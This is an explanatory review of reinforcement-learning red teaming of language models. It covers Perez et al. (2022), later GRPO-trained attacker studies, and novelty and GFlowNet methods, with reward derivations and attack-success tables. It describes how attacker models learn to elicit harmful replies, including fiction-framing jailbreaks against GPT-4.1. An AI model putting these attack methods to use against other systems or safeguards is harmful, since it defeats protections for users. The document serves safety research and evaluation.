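# Diversity versus attack success in reinforcement-learning red teaming, from Perez et al. (2022) onward

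## What the 2022 experiment did and found

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system, usually before release, to find out how it fails. For a language model, the attack is typically a question or an instruction, and the failure is a harmful reply, such as one that insults someone or leaks private data. Human testers can do this, but they are expensive and miss some failures. Microsoft prepared its Twitter chatbot Tay for many kinds of abuse but overlooked one that users found in 2016. They provoked Tay into racist and sexual tweets that reached more than 50,000 followers, and Microsoft withdrew it within 16 hours.

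In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), based mainly at DeepMind, used a second language model to write attacks on a chatbot. They compared four ways of generating questions that might draw an offensive reply. The simplest method drew offensive replies with 3.7% of its questions, while the most aggressive, reinforcement learning, did so with 42.3%. More than three quarters of the questions produced by reinforcement learning were variations on a single idea.

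### The loop and its three models

An attacker model writes a question, which counts as one test case, and the target model replies. A classifier then reads the question and the reply and estimates the probability that the reply is harmful. In this experiment, a reply was judged harmful if that probability was at least 0.5. The attack success rates below are the share of all test cases in a method's sample that drew a reply judged harmful. The procedure needs only the text of the target model's replies, not access to its internals.

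The attacker was Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on internet text and other sources. The target, *Dialogue-Prompted Gopher*, was the same model with a written prompt added. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced Gopher, explains that this prompt is roughly 800 tokens (word fragments) long and presents Gopher as a respectful, polite and inclusive assistant. The target had no further training, so it was an easy one by later standards. Perez and colleagues saw an advantage in using the same model as attacker and target, because they expected a large overlap between the problems a model has and the problems it can find.

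To make the classifier, Perez et al. fine-tuned a smaller Gopher model, with 1.4 billion parameters, on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) described that dataset in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*. They built it by asking crowdworkers to goad chatbots into unsafe replies and label each reply. It contains 5,784 dialogues with almost 79,000 utterances, about 40% of which are offensive. Perez et al. also used 2,598 human-written opening questions from the dataset as the human benchmark.

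### Four ways of writing questions

Zero-shot sampling is the simplest method. The attacker model received the line "List of questions to ask someone:" followed by the number 1, and continued the list. The prompt included no instruction to be provocative. The researchers cut each output after its first question mark, discarded duplicates, and kept sampling until they had half a million questions. Of these, 18,444 drew offensive replies.

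Stochastic few-shot sampling reuses those results without changing the attacker model's weights. Before each new question, the researchers drew five earlier ones and put them into the prompt as examples. The probability of drawing a question *x* with reply *y* was

p(x) ∝ e^(r(x,y)/T)

where r(x,y) is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive and T is a temperature. At the main setting of T = 0.1, a question with a score of 0.9 is about 3,000 times as likely to enter the prompt as one with a score of 0.1. At T = 1 it is only about twice as likely. A low temperature therefore fills the prompt with proven successes, while the fresh draw each time keeps the examples changing.

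For supervised fine-tuning, Perez and colleagues updated the attacker model's weights to make it more likely to generate questions like the successful zero-shot ones. They trained it on 90% of those questions and held back the rest for validation. They stopped after one pass through the data, partly to preserve variety.

Reinforcement learning started from that fine-tuned model. The attacker model wrote a question, the target model answered, and the classifier's score became a reward of

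−log(1 − r(x,y))

The reward is 0.69 for a classifier score of 0.5, 2.3 for 0.9 and 4.6 for 0.99, so it keeps rising as the score approaches 1. An output without a question mark received a reward of −3. The training algorithm, advantage actor-critic, raises the probability of outputs whose reward is higher than a learned prediction.

The researchers foresaw that this could collapse onto one high-scoring question, and they added a KL penalty to prevent it. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For the next token *w* at a given point in the text it is

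Σ p(w) log( p(w) / p₀(w) )

where p is the attacker model's current probability and p₀ is that of the fine-tuned model it started from. The sum is zero when the two agree and grows as they separate. The total loss gave this penalty a weight of α and the reinforcement-learning loss a weight of 1 − α, with α set to 0.4, 0.35 or 0.3. Later papers, among them Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, usually write the objective as reward minus β times the divergence. Dividing the 2022 loss by 1 − α gives β values of about 0.67, 0.54 and 0.43, so the weakest penalty had roughly two thirds of the force of the strongest.

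### Measuring variety

Perez et al. measured diversity mainly with Self-BLEU, which *Texygen* (Zhu, Lu et al., 2018) had introduced to detect mode collapse, the concentration of a model's outputs on one or a few patterns. BLEU is a machine translation score that counts how many of a sentence's word sequences also occur in a reference text. Self-BLEU scores each sentence in a set against the others and averages the results, so a higher value means a less diverse set.

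Suppose a set contains the questions "If you were invisible, what would you do?" and "If you were rich, what would you do?" They share seven of their eight words, five of their seven word pairs, three of their six three-word sequences and one of their five four-word sequences. BLEU in its usual form takes the geometric mean of those four fractions, which is 0.5, or 50 on a scale of 100. If the second question were "Where did your parents meet?", the score would be zero, because the two questions would share no words.

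A question is more likely to match another by chance in a larger set, so scores depend on how many questions are compared. Perez and colleagues took 2,598 questions from each method, the number available in the human set, and scored each question against 1,000 drawn from the same pool. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, later formalised the use of equal-sized subsamples to compare sets of different sizes. The 50 in the toy example is not directly comparable with the values in the table below.

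Self-BLEU also misses paraphrases. "How would you spend a day unseen?" shares almost no phrases with the invisibility question but asks nearly the same thing. Embedding distance addresses this by using a separate model to turn each text into a list of numbers. The distance between two texts is small when their lists point in similar directions. Hong and colleagues say that Self-BLEU captures the form of the text and embedding distance captures its meaning. The 2022 paper used only measures of form to compare its methods.

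### The results

The table gives the main results for the 280B attacker model and for the human questions. "Unique 3-grams" is the share of all three-word sequences in a set that are distinct, so a higher share means more variety.

| Source of questions | Offensive replies (%) | Offensive questions (%) | Self-BLEU | Unique 3-grams (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7 | 2.3 | 42.3 | 70.5 |
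| Few-shot, T = 0.1 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 44.3 | 66.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.7 | 9.0 | 49.8 | 61.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9 | 13.5 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7 | 19.5 | 79.3 | 33.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3 | 18.9 | 84.4 | 23.3 |
| Human questions | 11.7 | 35.6 | 48.5 | 69.1 |

Success rises and variety falls from row to row among the six machine methods, but the trade-off is very uneven. Few-shot sampling doubled the zero-shot success rate and raised Self-BLEU by two points. Supervised fine-tuning then added only one percentage point of success and raised Self-BLEU by another five and a half points. Reinforcement learning with the strongest penalty was close to the human questions on both measures.

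The largest change in diversity comes between α = 0.4 and α = 0.35, where Self-BLEU rises from 51.8 to 79.3 and success doubles from 13.9% to 27.7%. The next reduction in α raises success by about the same number of percentage points but Self-BLEU by only five points, since most of the variety has already gone. Three settings with one reported figure each are too few to distinguish a sharp threshold from a steep slope.

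At α = 0.3, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The typical question, what the target chatbot would do if it were invisible, was harmless in itself. It drew offensive replies because the chatbot tended to accept a dubious premise and build on it. When asked in other tests to choose a superpower, the chatbot picked invisibility, in one reply to spy on people. The classifier labeled 46.3% of all replies containing the word "invisibility" as offensive.

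Zero-shot questions had exposed this weakness before reinforcement learning was used. When Perez and colleagues grouped the successful zero-shot questions by meaning, one cluster included a question about becoming invisible, along with others about acting without rules or consequences. Reinforcement learning turned an occasional question into most of the output. A thousand questions from the α = 0.3 attacker elicit about 420 offensive replies, many of which reveal the same weakness in the chatbot.

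### How strict is the tradeoff?

The trade-off between diversity and attack success is less strict than it appears in the table, at least at moderate success rates. Perez and colleagues repeated zero-shot and few-shot sampling with a 7-billion-parameter Gopher as the attacker model. As they lowered the few-shot temperature from 1 to 0.001, the success rate rose from 5.4% to 13.4%, while Self-BLEU stayed between 32.8 and 33.7. Reinforcement learning at α = 0.4 reached nearly the same success rate, 13.9%, but with a Self-BLEU of 51.8.

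Part of that gap comes from the choice of attacker model, because the smaller Gopher wrote more varied questions from the start. Few-shot sampling keeps its advantage in a fairer comparison that measures each method against its own zero-shot baseline. Few-shot sampling with the 7B attacker raised attack success by 9.1 percentage points and Self-BLEU by 1.2 points. Reinforcement learning with the 280B attacker raised attack success by 10.2 percentage points and Self-BLEU by 9.5 points.

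However, 36.1% of the few-shot questions at the lowest temperature were themselves offensive, compared with 13.5% for reinforcement learning at α = 0.4. The human questions were similar to the few-shot ones, with 35.6% offensive. In the 280B few-shot set, for which the paper gives the breakdown, offensive questions drew offensive replies about 35% of the time and inoffensive ones under 6%. The 13.4% is therefore less informative about how a chatbot treats polite users.

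In the 2022 results, no few-shot setting had an attack success rate above 14%. Every setting that exceeded that rate used reinforcement learning with a weakened penalty and produced repetitive attacks, so the tradeoff between diversity and attack success matters mainly at high success rates.

In a small replication, *No Offense Taken*, Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku (2023) found a similar pattern when they ran all four methods with GPT-2 Large (about 770 million parameters) against the chatbot BlenderBot. Few-shot sampling raised success from 1.7% to 14.7%, while Self-BLEU rose only from 37.0 to 39.5. Reinforcement learning that started from a model fine-tuned on the few-shot questions reached 68.9%, but its Self-BLEU was 59.5 and 83% of its questions contained the same sexual word. The same training reached only 4.2% when it started from a model fine-tuned on zero-shot questions. Srivastava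 and colleagues noticed that the sexual word was already frequent in the few-shot questions, which makes it similar to "invisible".

The effect also appears in newer models. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, used a newer training algorithm and rewarded a 14-billion-parameter attacker only for success against a fixed target model. After twelve updates to the attacker, the average embedding distance between its attacks on the same topic had halved, though this was a single run.

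### What the researchers made of it

Perez and colleagues saw the methods as complementary and did not present the narrowing as a failure. In their view, diverse sets cover many possible faults, and difficult sets stand in for adversarial users. The point about coverage is sound. The point about adversarial users fits someone who has found one trick and repeats it, but the paid adversaries in the table wrote much more varied questions, with about three times the share of unique 3-grams of the α = 0.3 set. Still, of the 100 noun phrases in the generated questions that most often led to offensive replies, 35 never appeared in what the human testers wrote.

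Perez and colleagues also wrote that zero-shot sampling, few-shot sampling, reinforcement learning and the human questions form a Pareto frontier, meaning that none beats another on both success and variety. That is true for the 280B attacker. But few-shot sampling with the 7B attacker at the lowest temperature has both higher success and more variety than the human questions and every 280B method except reinforcement learning.

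Perez et al. reported that the classifier was right 84.5% of the time on held-out dialogues. They warned that such classifiers are often inaccurate or biased, with false alarms that require a human check and misses that hide whole kinds of failure. These errors matter most for the low success rates. If the classifier wrongly flagged just 2% of inoffensive replies, false alarms would make up more than half of the zero-shot successes. Reinforcement learning raises a different concern, because a reward based on the classifier is as high for a false alarm as for a truly offensive reply.

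The classifier initially flagged 3.5 times as many questions as replies because it had learned to associate speaking first with being offensive. In its training data, a human always spoke first, and human turns were 3.5 times as likely to be offensive. Adding "Hello" before each question removed the excess, and the percentages of offensive questions in the table include this correction.

Perez et al. acknowledged BLEU's limitations and checked it against three other measures: unique 3-grams, the entropy of the 3-gram distribution and a coefficient fitted to word frequencies. All four measures ranked the six 280B methods in the same order. This agreement is reassuring about diversity of wording but is little evidence about diversity of meaning, because all four count words or word sequences. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024), which compares such scores on news summaries,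 recommends reporting Self-BLEU with measures that correlate only weakly with it, and always reporting text length, since many diversity scores change with length alone. These refinements would hardly change the conclusion about the α = 0.3 questions, but they might change closer comparisons, such as few-shot sampling against supervised fine-tuning.

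## Why training on success narrows the attacks

Perez and colleagues trained their attacker model to maximise expected reward, which is the average reward of the questions it writes:

J = Σ π(x) R(x)

Here π(x) is the probability that the attacker model writes question x, and R(x) is the reward for that question. The sum doesn't measure how much the questions differ from one another, so variety adds no reward. An attacker model that repeats one maximum-reward question a thousand times scores the same as one that writes a thousand different maximum-reward questions.

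*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), a paper on training with rewards for correct answers, proves the general result. If all correct responses earn the same reward, every way of dividing probability among them is optimal, including giving all of it to one.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that when one response scores slightly higher than the rest, the model that maximizes expected reward produces only that response. They pointed out that this problem is separate from poor exploration and from errors in the reward. A red-team model trained this way would therefore end up repeating one question even with a flawless classifier and an exhaustive search.

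### How an early lead grows

The objective permits repetition, but the learning process also pushes towards it. The attacker model earns reward only for questions it actually writes, so a common success gets more reinforcement than a rare one. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this in an idealised setting where a model chooses among fixed outcomes. The ratio between the probabilities of outcomes i and j changes at the rate

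d/dt log(π_i / π_j) = π_i a_i − π_j a_j

where a is an outcome's advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. Suppose one attack makes up 6% of the samples and another makes up 4%, and both succeed equally often. Their advantages are equal, but the first attack's term is 1.5 times as large, so its lead grows. A larger share then increases the term further. Among equally good attacks, the winner is the one that was more common at the start.

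In a test on a grid with four equally rewarded regions, a standard algorithm put most of its probability on one region, even with an exploration bonus. Sinha and colleagues overstate the case when they call such collapse inevitable. In their equation, the drift toward one outcome stops if every outcome earns the same reward, because no outcome then has an advantage. A KL penalty also changes the objective, and therefore the optimum.

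### The optimum under a KL penalty

With a penalty of weight β, the attacker model maximises

Σ π(x) R(x) − β Σ π(x) log( π(x) / π_ref(x) )

where π_ref(x) is the probability of the question under the reference model. The probabilities π(x) must sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the optimum. It adds a multiplier λ for the constraint, differentiates with respect to π(x) and sets the result to zero:

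R(x) − β( log( π(x) / π_ref(x) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0

Solving for π(x), and collecting everything that does not depend on x into a constant, gives

π*(x) ∝ π_ref(x) · e^(R(x)/β)

The best attacker model under the penalty therefore gives each question its probability under the reference model multiplied by e^(R(x)/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The 2022 few-shot method used a rule of the same form to choose its examples, with the zero-shot questions as the reference and the temperature T in place of β.

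If two questions have equal rewards and one was ten times as likely as the other before training, it is still ten times as likely at the optimum. When rewards differ, training multiplies the higher-scoring question's relative likelihood by a factor that grows exponentially as β shrinks.

The penalty keeps every question that the reference model can write above zero probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that the penalty prevents mode collapse. That is true only in a formal sense, because a question with a probability of one in a billion will not appear in any practical test set.

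A trained model can also end up far from its intended distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment with very small models and a KL-based objective. From all eight random starting models, the share of valid outputs approached 1 while entropy, a measure of how widely the outputs spread, approached zero. Other models of the same type came much closer to the intended distribution, but one produced valid outputs only 43% of the time.

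### A worked example

With the 2022 reward of −log(1 − r), the factor e^(R/β) equals (1 − r)^(−1/β), where β = α/(1 − α).

Suppose one family of questions makes up 5% of the initial samples and always scores 0.8, while every other question scores 0.05. Training multiplies the family's weight, relative to the other questions, by (0.95/0.20)^(1/β), or 4.75^(1/β). At α = 0.4 this factor is about 10.4. The family's weight becomes 0.05 × 10.4 = 0.52, against 0.95 for everything else, so its share rises to 35%.

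| α | β | Factor gained by the family | Family's share at the optimum (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 1 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 10.4 | 35 |
| 0.35 | 0.54 | 18.1 | 49 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 37.9 | 67 |

Much of this concentration comes from the logarithm in the reward. If the reward were the plain classifier score, the family would make up only 14% of the samples at α = 0.4 and 23% at α = 0.3. With the logarithm, a family that scored 0.99 would make up 98% of the samples even at α = 0.4.

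The example illustrates the mechanism but does not model the actual run. Real questions have a wide range of scores, and training may not reach the optimum. Perez and colleagues also applied the penalty token by token and rescaled the reward predictions during training, and either choice can change the effective β. The smooth rise in the example does not reproduce the sudden loss of variety they measured between α = 0.4 and α = 0.35.

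Because the optimum multiplies the reference model's probabilities, the starting model should strongly affect the result. The small replication by Srivastava and colleagues fits this. Their model fine-tuned on few-shot questions had a success rate of 42.1% and a Self-BLEU of 51.0 before reinforcement learning, which raised both. Their model fine-tuned on zero-shot questions started with a success rate of 3.7%. Reinforcement learning barely raised that rate and made the questions more varied, lowering Self-BLEU from 45.0 to 38.8. A likely reason is that training produced few successes to reinforce.

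The repetitive questions from the few-shot branch also worked on two chatbots not used in training, with success rates of 74.5% and 44.9%, so their success was not limited to the original target. However, the same classifier judged all the replies, and its false alarms could have inflated all of these figures.

### The same narrowing in newer models

Many recent studies train attackers with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The attacker model writes a group of attacks for the same harmful goal. Each attack's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

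Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues used this algorithm in their AdvGRPO system (*Learning to Attack and Defend*, 2026). They first trained attackers against a fixed target, then trained attacker and target in alternation. With one attack per held-out goal, training raised a 14-billion-parameter attacker's success rate against OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 23.3% to 79.1%. The attacks also became alike, and almost all presented the request as material for a thriller or crime novel.

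Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two ways to keep the attacker's choice of tokens more random. A bonus for randomness in the first five tokens of each attack lowered Self-BLEU from 0.42 to 0.30 and raised embedding distance from 0.30 to 0.34. It also cut attack success, measured with eight attacks per goal, from 83.9% to 73.4%. A somewhat larger bonus made the text incoherent. The second method, which rebalanced the updates to hold randomness steady, left both success and embedding distance almost unchanged.

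The researchers also read samples of the attacks and found that the bonus had added settings such as documentaries and training courses, but each attack still placed the request inside a harmless fictional or professional scenario. They concluded that the attacks had collapsed in strategy, which varying the wording does not fix.

The comparison includes no untrained attacker, so it does not show how much training reduced variety. The attacker's prompt also described a strategy, and part of the reward depended on following it. That could have narrowed the attacks by itself.

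### Measuring the loss of variety

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tried to reproduce the AdvGRPO result without that complication. The attacker's prompt described no strategies, and the reward was 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.005, so it barely restrained the attacker. By the formula above, the probability of a successful attack relative to a failed one would grow by a factor of e^200.

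In each of three runs, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 attacker and a smaller target, Phi-4-mini, trained in alternation for 12 rounds. Each round had two attacker updates and one target update, which trained the target to refuse attacks that had worked. After every attacker update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful goals outside its training set.

Tava summarised variety with a measure called attack diversity retention. For each goal b, the average embedding distance between pairs of attacks after update u is d_b(u). Retention compares the total over all goals with the total for the untrained attacker:

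ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0)

A value of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as before training. In one run, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, a retention of 0.60.

On fresh attacks after the last round, retention was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in the three runs. Over the same period, the share of goals on which the first attack succeeded against the original target, without its later training, rose from 4% or less to 85%, 58% and 77%.

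Retention rose before it fell. It reached 1.41 in one run, where it stayed above 1 for eight updates, and 1.66 in another. A researcher who ran only a short experiment could therefore have concluded that training increased variety.

The mix of strategies also changed, as fictional and hypothetical framings grew from 14% of successful attacks in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. But the narrowing was milder than in 2022. At the end, only 13% to 21% of attack pairs were near-duplicates by Tava's cutoff, and in one run the most common strategy accounted for 32% of successes.

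Part of the measured fall in diversity occurred because the attacks grew longer during training, and longer texts tend to have smaller embedding distances. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, final retention was higher, between 0.68 and 0.72. Tava also decided to stop after seeing intermediate results, which makes the reported confidence intervals somewhat optimistic.

### Looking for the cause

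In a follow-up study, Tava compared three versions of this training, each run for 24 attacker updates. The target stayed fixed in one version and trained alongside the attacker in another. In the third, the target also trained, but the attacker had half the learning rate. Attack success in the table is the share of all 208 attacks, across the 26 goals, that succeeded against the untrained target.

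| Version | Retention after 12 updates | Retention after 24 updates | Attack success after 12 updates (%) | Attack success after 24 updates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target | 0.496 | 0.519 | 61.1 | 67.3 |
| Co-trained target | 0.891 | 0.552 | 50.0 | 83.7 |
| Co-trained target, slower attacker | 0.995 | 0.705 | 16.3 | 53.4 |

Narrowing came soonest when the target was fixed, so it does not depend on a changing target. Training the target delayed the narrowing, but by the end the two versions with the normal learning rate had lost nearly the same amount of variety. The slower attacker kept more variety largely because it had learned less. When both attackers had success rates between 40% and 50%, its average retention was 0.75, compared with 0.93 for the faster attacker with a co-trained target.

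In all 72 comparisons from the first study's three runs, successful attacks were less varied than the full set. Early in those runs, the spread among successful attacks was 73% to 87% of the spread among all attacks. An attacker that only reproduced its first successes would have kept roughly that much variety, but the runs ended at 61% to 63%. The further loss fits a self-reinforcing lead, although the two sets of figures come from different goals.

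New attacks also did better when they resembled old successes. Tava matched each attack to the most similar attack on the same goal from the previous iteration. If that earlier attack had succeeded, the new one was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed. The advantage was about the same whether the target stayed fixed or had been updated.

GRPO can turn a small difference in success like this into a strong preference. Late in training with the co-trained target, more than 80% of attacks began with the same four words. Over the last six iterations, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time, and the others succeeded 52% of the time. Suppose that 10 of the 16 attacks in a group succeed. The average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so a success has an advantage of 0.77 and a failure has an advantage of −1.29. A type of attack that succeeds 52%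 of the time then has an average advantage of about −0.2, so training makes it rarer even though it succeeds more often than it fails. Tava measured average advantages between −0.12 and −0.18 for the less common openings during part of this period.

Attacks on the same goal shared few three-word sequences throughout, so overlap in these sequences barely changed in any version. A test of wording alone would not have detected this narrowing.

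Tava found little sign that very large updates or the selection of training examples caused the loss. The remaining explanation is that some attacks work better than others, and rewarding only success makes them more common. The evidence supports this explanation but does not establish it, because each version ran only once. The first two versions had identical settings through the second attacker update, yet their retention already differed by 0.16 at that point. The much larger gap after 12 updates is harder to attribute to chance, since all four runs with a co-trained target and the normal learning rate still had retention of at least 0.70 by then.

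Tava did not test whether changing the reward would restore variety, or measure whether an update made a given successful attack more likely. In the three earlier runs, strategies overrepresented among successes showed little tendency to spread in the next iteration, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.15. A single classifier also judged every attack, so the advantage of familiar attacks may partly reflect bias in the classifier rather than weaknesses in the target.

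## Training the attacker for novelty or for proportional sampling

Hong and colleagues (2024) added a reward for test cases that differ from earlier ones when training the attacker model. In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained the attacker to write each test case with a probability proportional to that test case's reward, rather than to maximize its reward.

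### A reward that fades with repetition

The method of Hong and colleagues, curiosity-driven red teaming, borrows from reinforcement-learning research on exploration. The attacker model maximises the average of

R(y) − β log( π(x) / π_ref(x) ) − λ_E log π(x) + λ₁B₁(x) + λ₂B₂(x)

R(y) is the classifier's score for the target model's reply, and the second term is the usual KL penalty. The third is an entropy bonus, which pays the attacker for spreading its probability widely. B₁ and B₂ are novelty rewards. B₁ is the negative of the test case's Self-BLEU score against everything the attacker has written so far in training. B₂ does the same for meaning:

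B₂(x) = −Σ cos( φ(x), φ(x′) )

Here φ(x) is the embedding of x, the sum runs over all earlier test cases x′, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point the same way. Both novelty rewards had a weight of 1, compared with 0.01 for the entropy bonus and 0.001 for the KL penalty. For targets that follow instructions, the researchers also penalised gibberish.

The entropy bonus alone cannot do much at these weights. Adding it to the earlier derivation of the KL-penalised optimum gives

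π*(x) ∝ π_ref(x)^(β/(β+λ_E)) · e^(R/(β+λ_E))

The exponent on the reference model is 1/11, so if two questions earn the same reward and one was 1,000 times as likely as the other before training, it is only about twice as likely at the optimum. But a difference of 0.1 in reward still multiplies relative likelihood by about 9,000, so the bonus weakens the reference model's influence while barely reducing how strongly the attacker favors the top-scoring attack.

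Novelty rewards depend on the attacker's past questions as well as its current one. Suppose the reward is the classifier's score minus the question's average similarity to past test cases. A familiar kind of question with a score of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.7 gets a reward of 0.2, while an untried kind with a score of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.2 gets 0.4. As the attacker repeats the new kind, its similarity to past test cases rises and its reward falls. No single attack stays the best, so the attacker has an incentive to keep changing its questions.

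### What the novelty reward achieved

Hong and colleagues used GPT-2, with 137 million parameters, as the attacker. In the first task, it added a few words to the opening of a film review, and a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on such reviews continued the text. In the second, it read three ordinary instructions and wrote a fourth, which GPT2-alpaca or the 7-billion-parameter Dolly-v2 then answered. They ran each method three times and measured attack success over every test case written during training, about 100,000 in the first task and 40,000 in the second.

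On film reviews, the novelty method matched plain reinforcement learning on attack success and produced more varied test cases by both Self-BLEU and embedding distance. Against GPT2-alpaca and Dolly, it also succeeded more often. The researchers suggest that effective attacks were harder to find against these models, so exploration helped. A rival method that rewarded varied replies, rather than varied test cases, produced less variety. Its attacker could ask nearly the same question repeatedly and get different answers.

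The gap was widest in a test on GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. The novelty method found about 50,000 distinct test cases whose replies scored above 0.9. Four runs of plain reinforcement learning found 11, 39, 69 and 8,395. Test cases counted as distinct if their strings differed at all, so many of the 50,000 could share an idea.

In ablations on the film-review task, raising the KL weight increased variety but lowered success, and no setting matched the novelty method on both. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2.0 made test cases more varied, but much less so than novelty rewards did. The entropy bonus alone slightly improved success and embedding distance and left Self-BLEU unchanged, as expected from the calculation above. The Self-BLEU reward improved both measures of variety, and all three additions together produced the most variety.

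A weakness of these comparisons is that researchers trained the attacker directly on the two measures they then used to judge its variety. In *RedRFT*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) rebuilt five reinforcement-learning methods on shared code and scored them with a different measure, which counts a test case as diverse if few others lie near it in embedding space. They also excluded gibberish, which earlier evaluations had left in. No method scored above 0.5 on their combined measure of toxicity and diversity. The novelty method did worse than a variant called DiveR-CT, which limits gibberish and adjusts the weight of that limit during training. Zheng and colleagues used GPT-2 as both attacker and target, so their ranking may not hold for larger models.

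The reward weights are also hard to set. Hong and colleagues warn that novelty can dominate the objective and that the right balance may depend on the model and task. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) added a diversity reward when training an 8-billion-parameter attacker. In some runs, the reward raised both variety and success on kinds of attack absent from training. It also made learning less stable, and some runs collapsed and produced very poor attackers.

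### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee and colleagues used a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, a training method that aims to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. If one test case has twice the reward of another, the attacker should write it twice as often, and the weaker one should still appear. The reward is

R(x) = exp( (1/β) · E[log p(harmful | x, y)] ) · p_ref(x)^(1/γ)

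The first factor uses the classifier's probability that a reply is harmful, with the logarithm averaged over five replies to the same test case. The second is the test case's probability under the reference model, which favours natural language. Lee and colleagues set β to 0.1 and γ to 1.

Training minimises the trajectory balance loss,

L(x) = ( log Z + log p(x) − log R(x) )²

where p(x) is the attacker's probability of writing x, and Z is a learned estimate of the total reward of all possible test cases. The loss is zero everywhere only when p(x) = R(x)/Z, which is proportional sampling.

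If there are only two possible test cases, with rewards of 4 and 1, then Z is 5 and the right probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. An attacker that has collapsed to probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.05 on the first test case and 9 on the second. The large loss on the second test case produces a strong correction, but only if that test case is in the training batch, and this attacker would write it about once in a hundred attempts.

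The method therefore trains off-policy, meaning on test cases that the current attacker did not necessarily write. About half come from a buffer of test cases found earlier, and the current attacker writes the rest, often at a randomly chosen sampling temperature. The loss has the same minimum wherever the test cases come from.

In a second stage, Lee and colleagues discarded the trained attacker but kept its test cases that scored above 0.7 and were reasonably fluent. They then fine-tuned the original attacker to imitate these test cases, counting each one equally, whether it scored 0.71 or 0.99. This stage took two hours, after almost 42 hours of GFlowNet training.

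### The same optimum by another route

With γ = 1, the GFlowNet target is

p(x) ∝ p_ref(x) · e^(r(x)/β), where r(x) = E[log p(harmful | x, y)]

Proportional sampling targets a distribution with exactly the form of the KL-penalised optimum. A value of γ above 1 corresponds to adding an entropy bonus, and the weights that Hong and colleagues chose for the KL penalty and the entropy bonus would give γ = 11. In practice, proportional sampling differs from KL-penalised training in its reward, off-policy exploration and retraining stage.

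The choice of reward affects how strongly the attacker favors the highest-scoring test cases. Under the GFlowNet reward at β = 0.1, a test case that always scores 0.99 gets 2.6 times the weight of one that always scores 0.9. Under the 2022 reward of −log(1 − r) at α = 0.3, it would get 215 times the weight. The GFlowNet reward separates failures from successes sharply but weights successes almost equally, so the attacker has less incentive to settle on one of them. Retraining with equal weights reduces that incentive further.

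### Results on Gemma-2b-it

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small GPT-2 attacker on 3,003 existing harmful prompts, then trained it against Gemma-2b-it, a Google chat model, and tested it on ten other models. The judge was Llama-Guard, a language model trained to classify unsafe conversations. Each rate below is the share of 1,024 test cases from the finished attacker that scored above 0.5, averaged over five runs.

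| Method | Success on Gemma-2b-it (%) | Success on ten other models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 18.31 | 7.71 to 27.31 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 98.45 | 0 on nine, 90.81 on Mistral-7b |
| Novelty method | 0.00 | 0 on all ten |
| GFlowNet alone | 11.57 | 4.48 to 43.64 |
| GFlowNet with retraining | 85.16 | 22.94 to 77.16 |

These targets date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. The contrast between methods is more likely to hold. The attacker trained with plain reinforcement learning wrote almost the same test case every time, which nearly always worked on the training target but never worked on nine of the other ten models.

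The GFlowNet alone was less successful than few-shot prompting on Gemma-2b-it and on nine of the ten other models. Most of the final success rate came from the retraining stage, but that stage needs test cases to imitate. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, Lee and colleagues collected 9,021 test cases that passed the filter from the GFlowNet and none from the novelty method.

The logarithm in the reward may explain part of that difference. If a reply's score rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the score itself grows by only 0.009, which a novelty reward with a weight of 1 easily outweighs, but its logarithm grows by 2.3. On a target that almost never fails, the GFlowNet attacker can still learn which unsuccessful prompts came closest to working, while the novelty attacker learns mainly to produce different prompts. The novelty attacker's test cases against Llama-2-7b-chat were more varied than those of the GFlowNet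 with retraining, with an average embedding distance of 0.85 against 0.68.

Lee and colleagues also used the attacks for defence. They fine-tuned Gemma-2b-it to refuse 1,024 test cases from one method at a time, then attacked each tuned model with every method. Tuning on the retrained GFlowNet's test cases cut that attacker's success rate from 85.16% to 3.75%. When Gemma was tuned on any other method's test cases, the retrained GFlowNet still succeeded at least 81% of the time.

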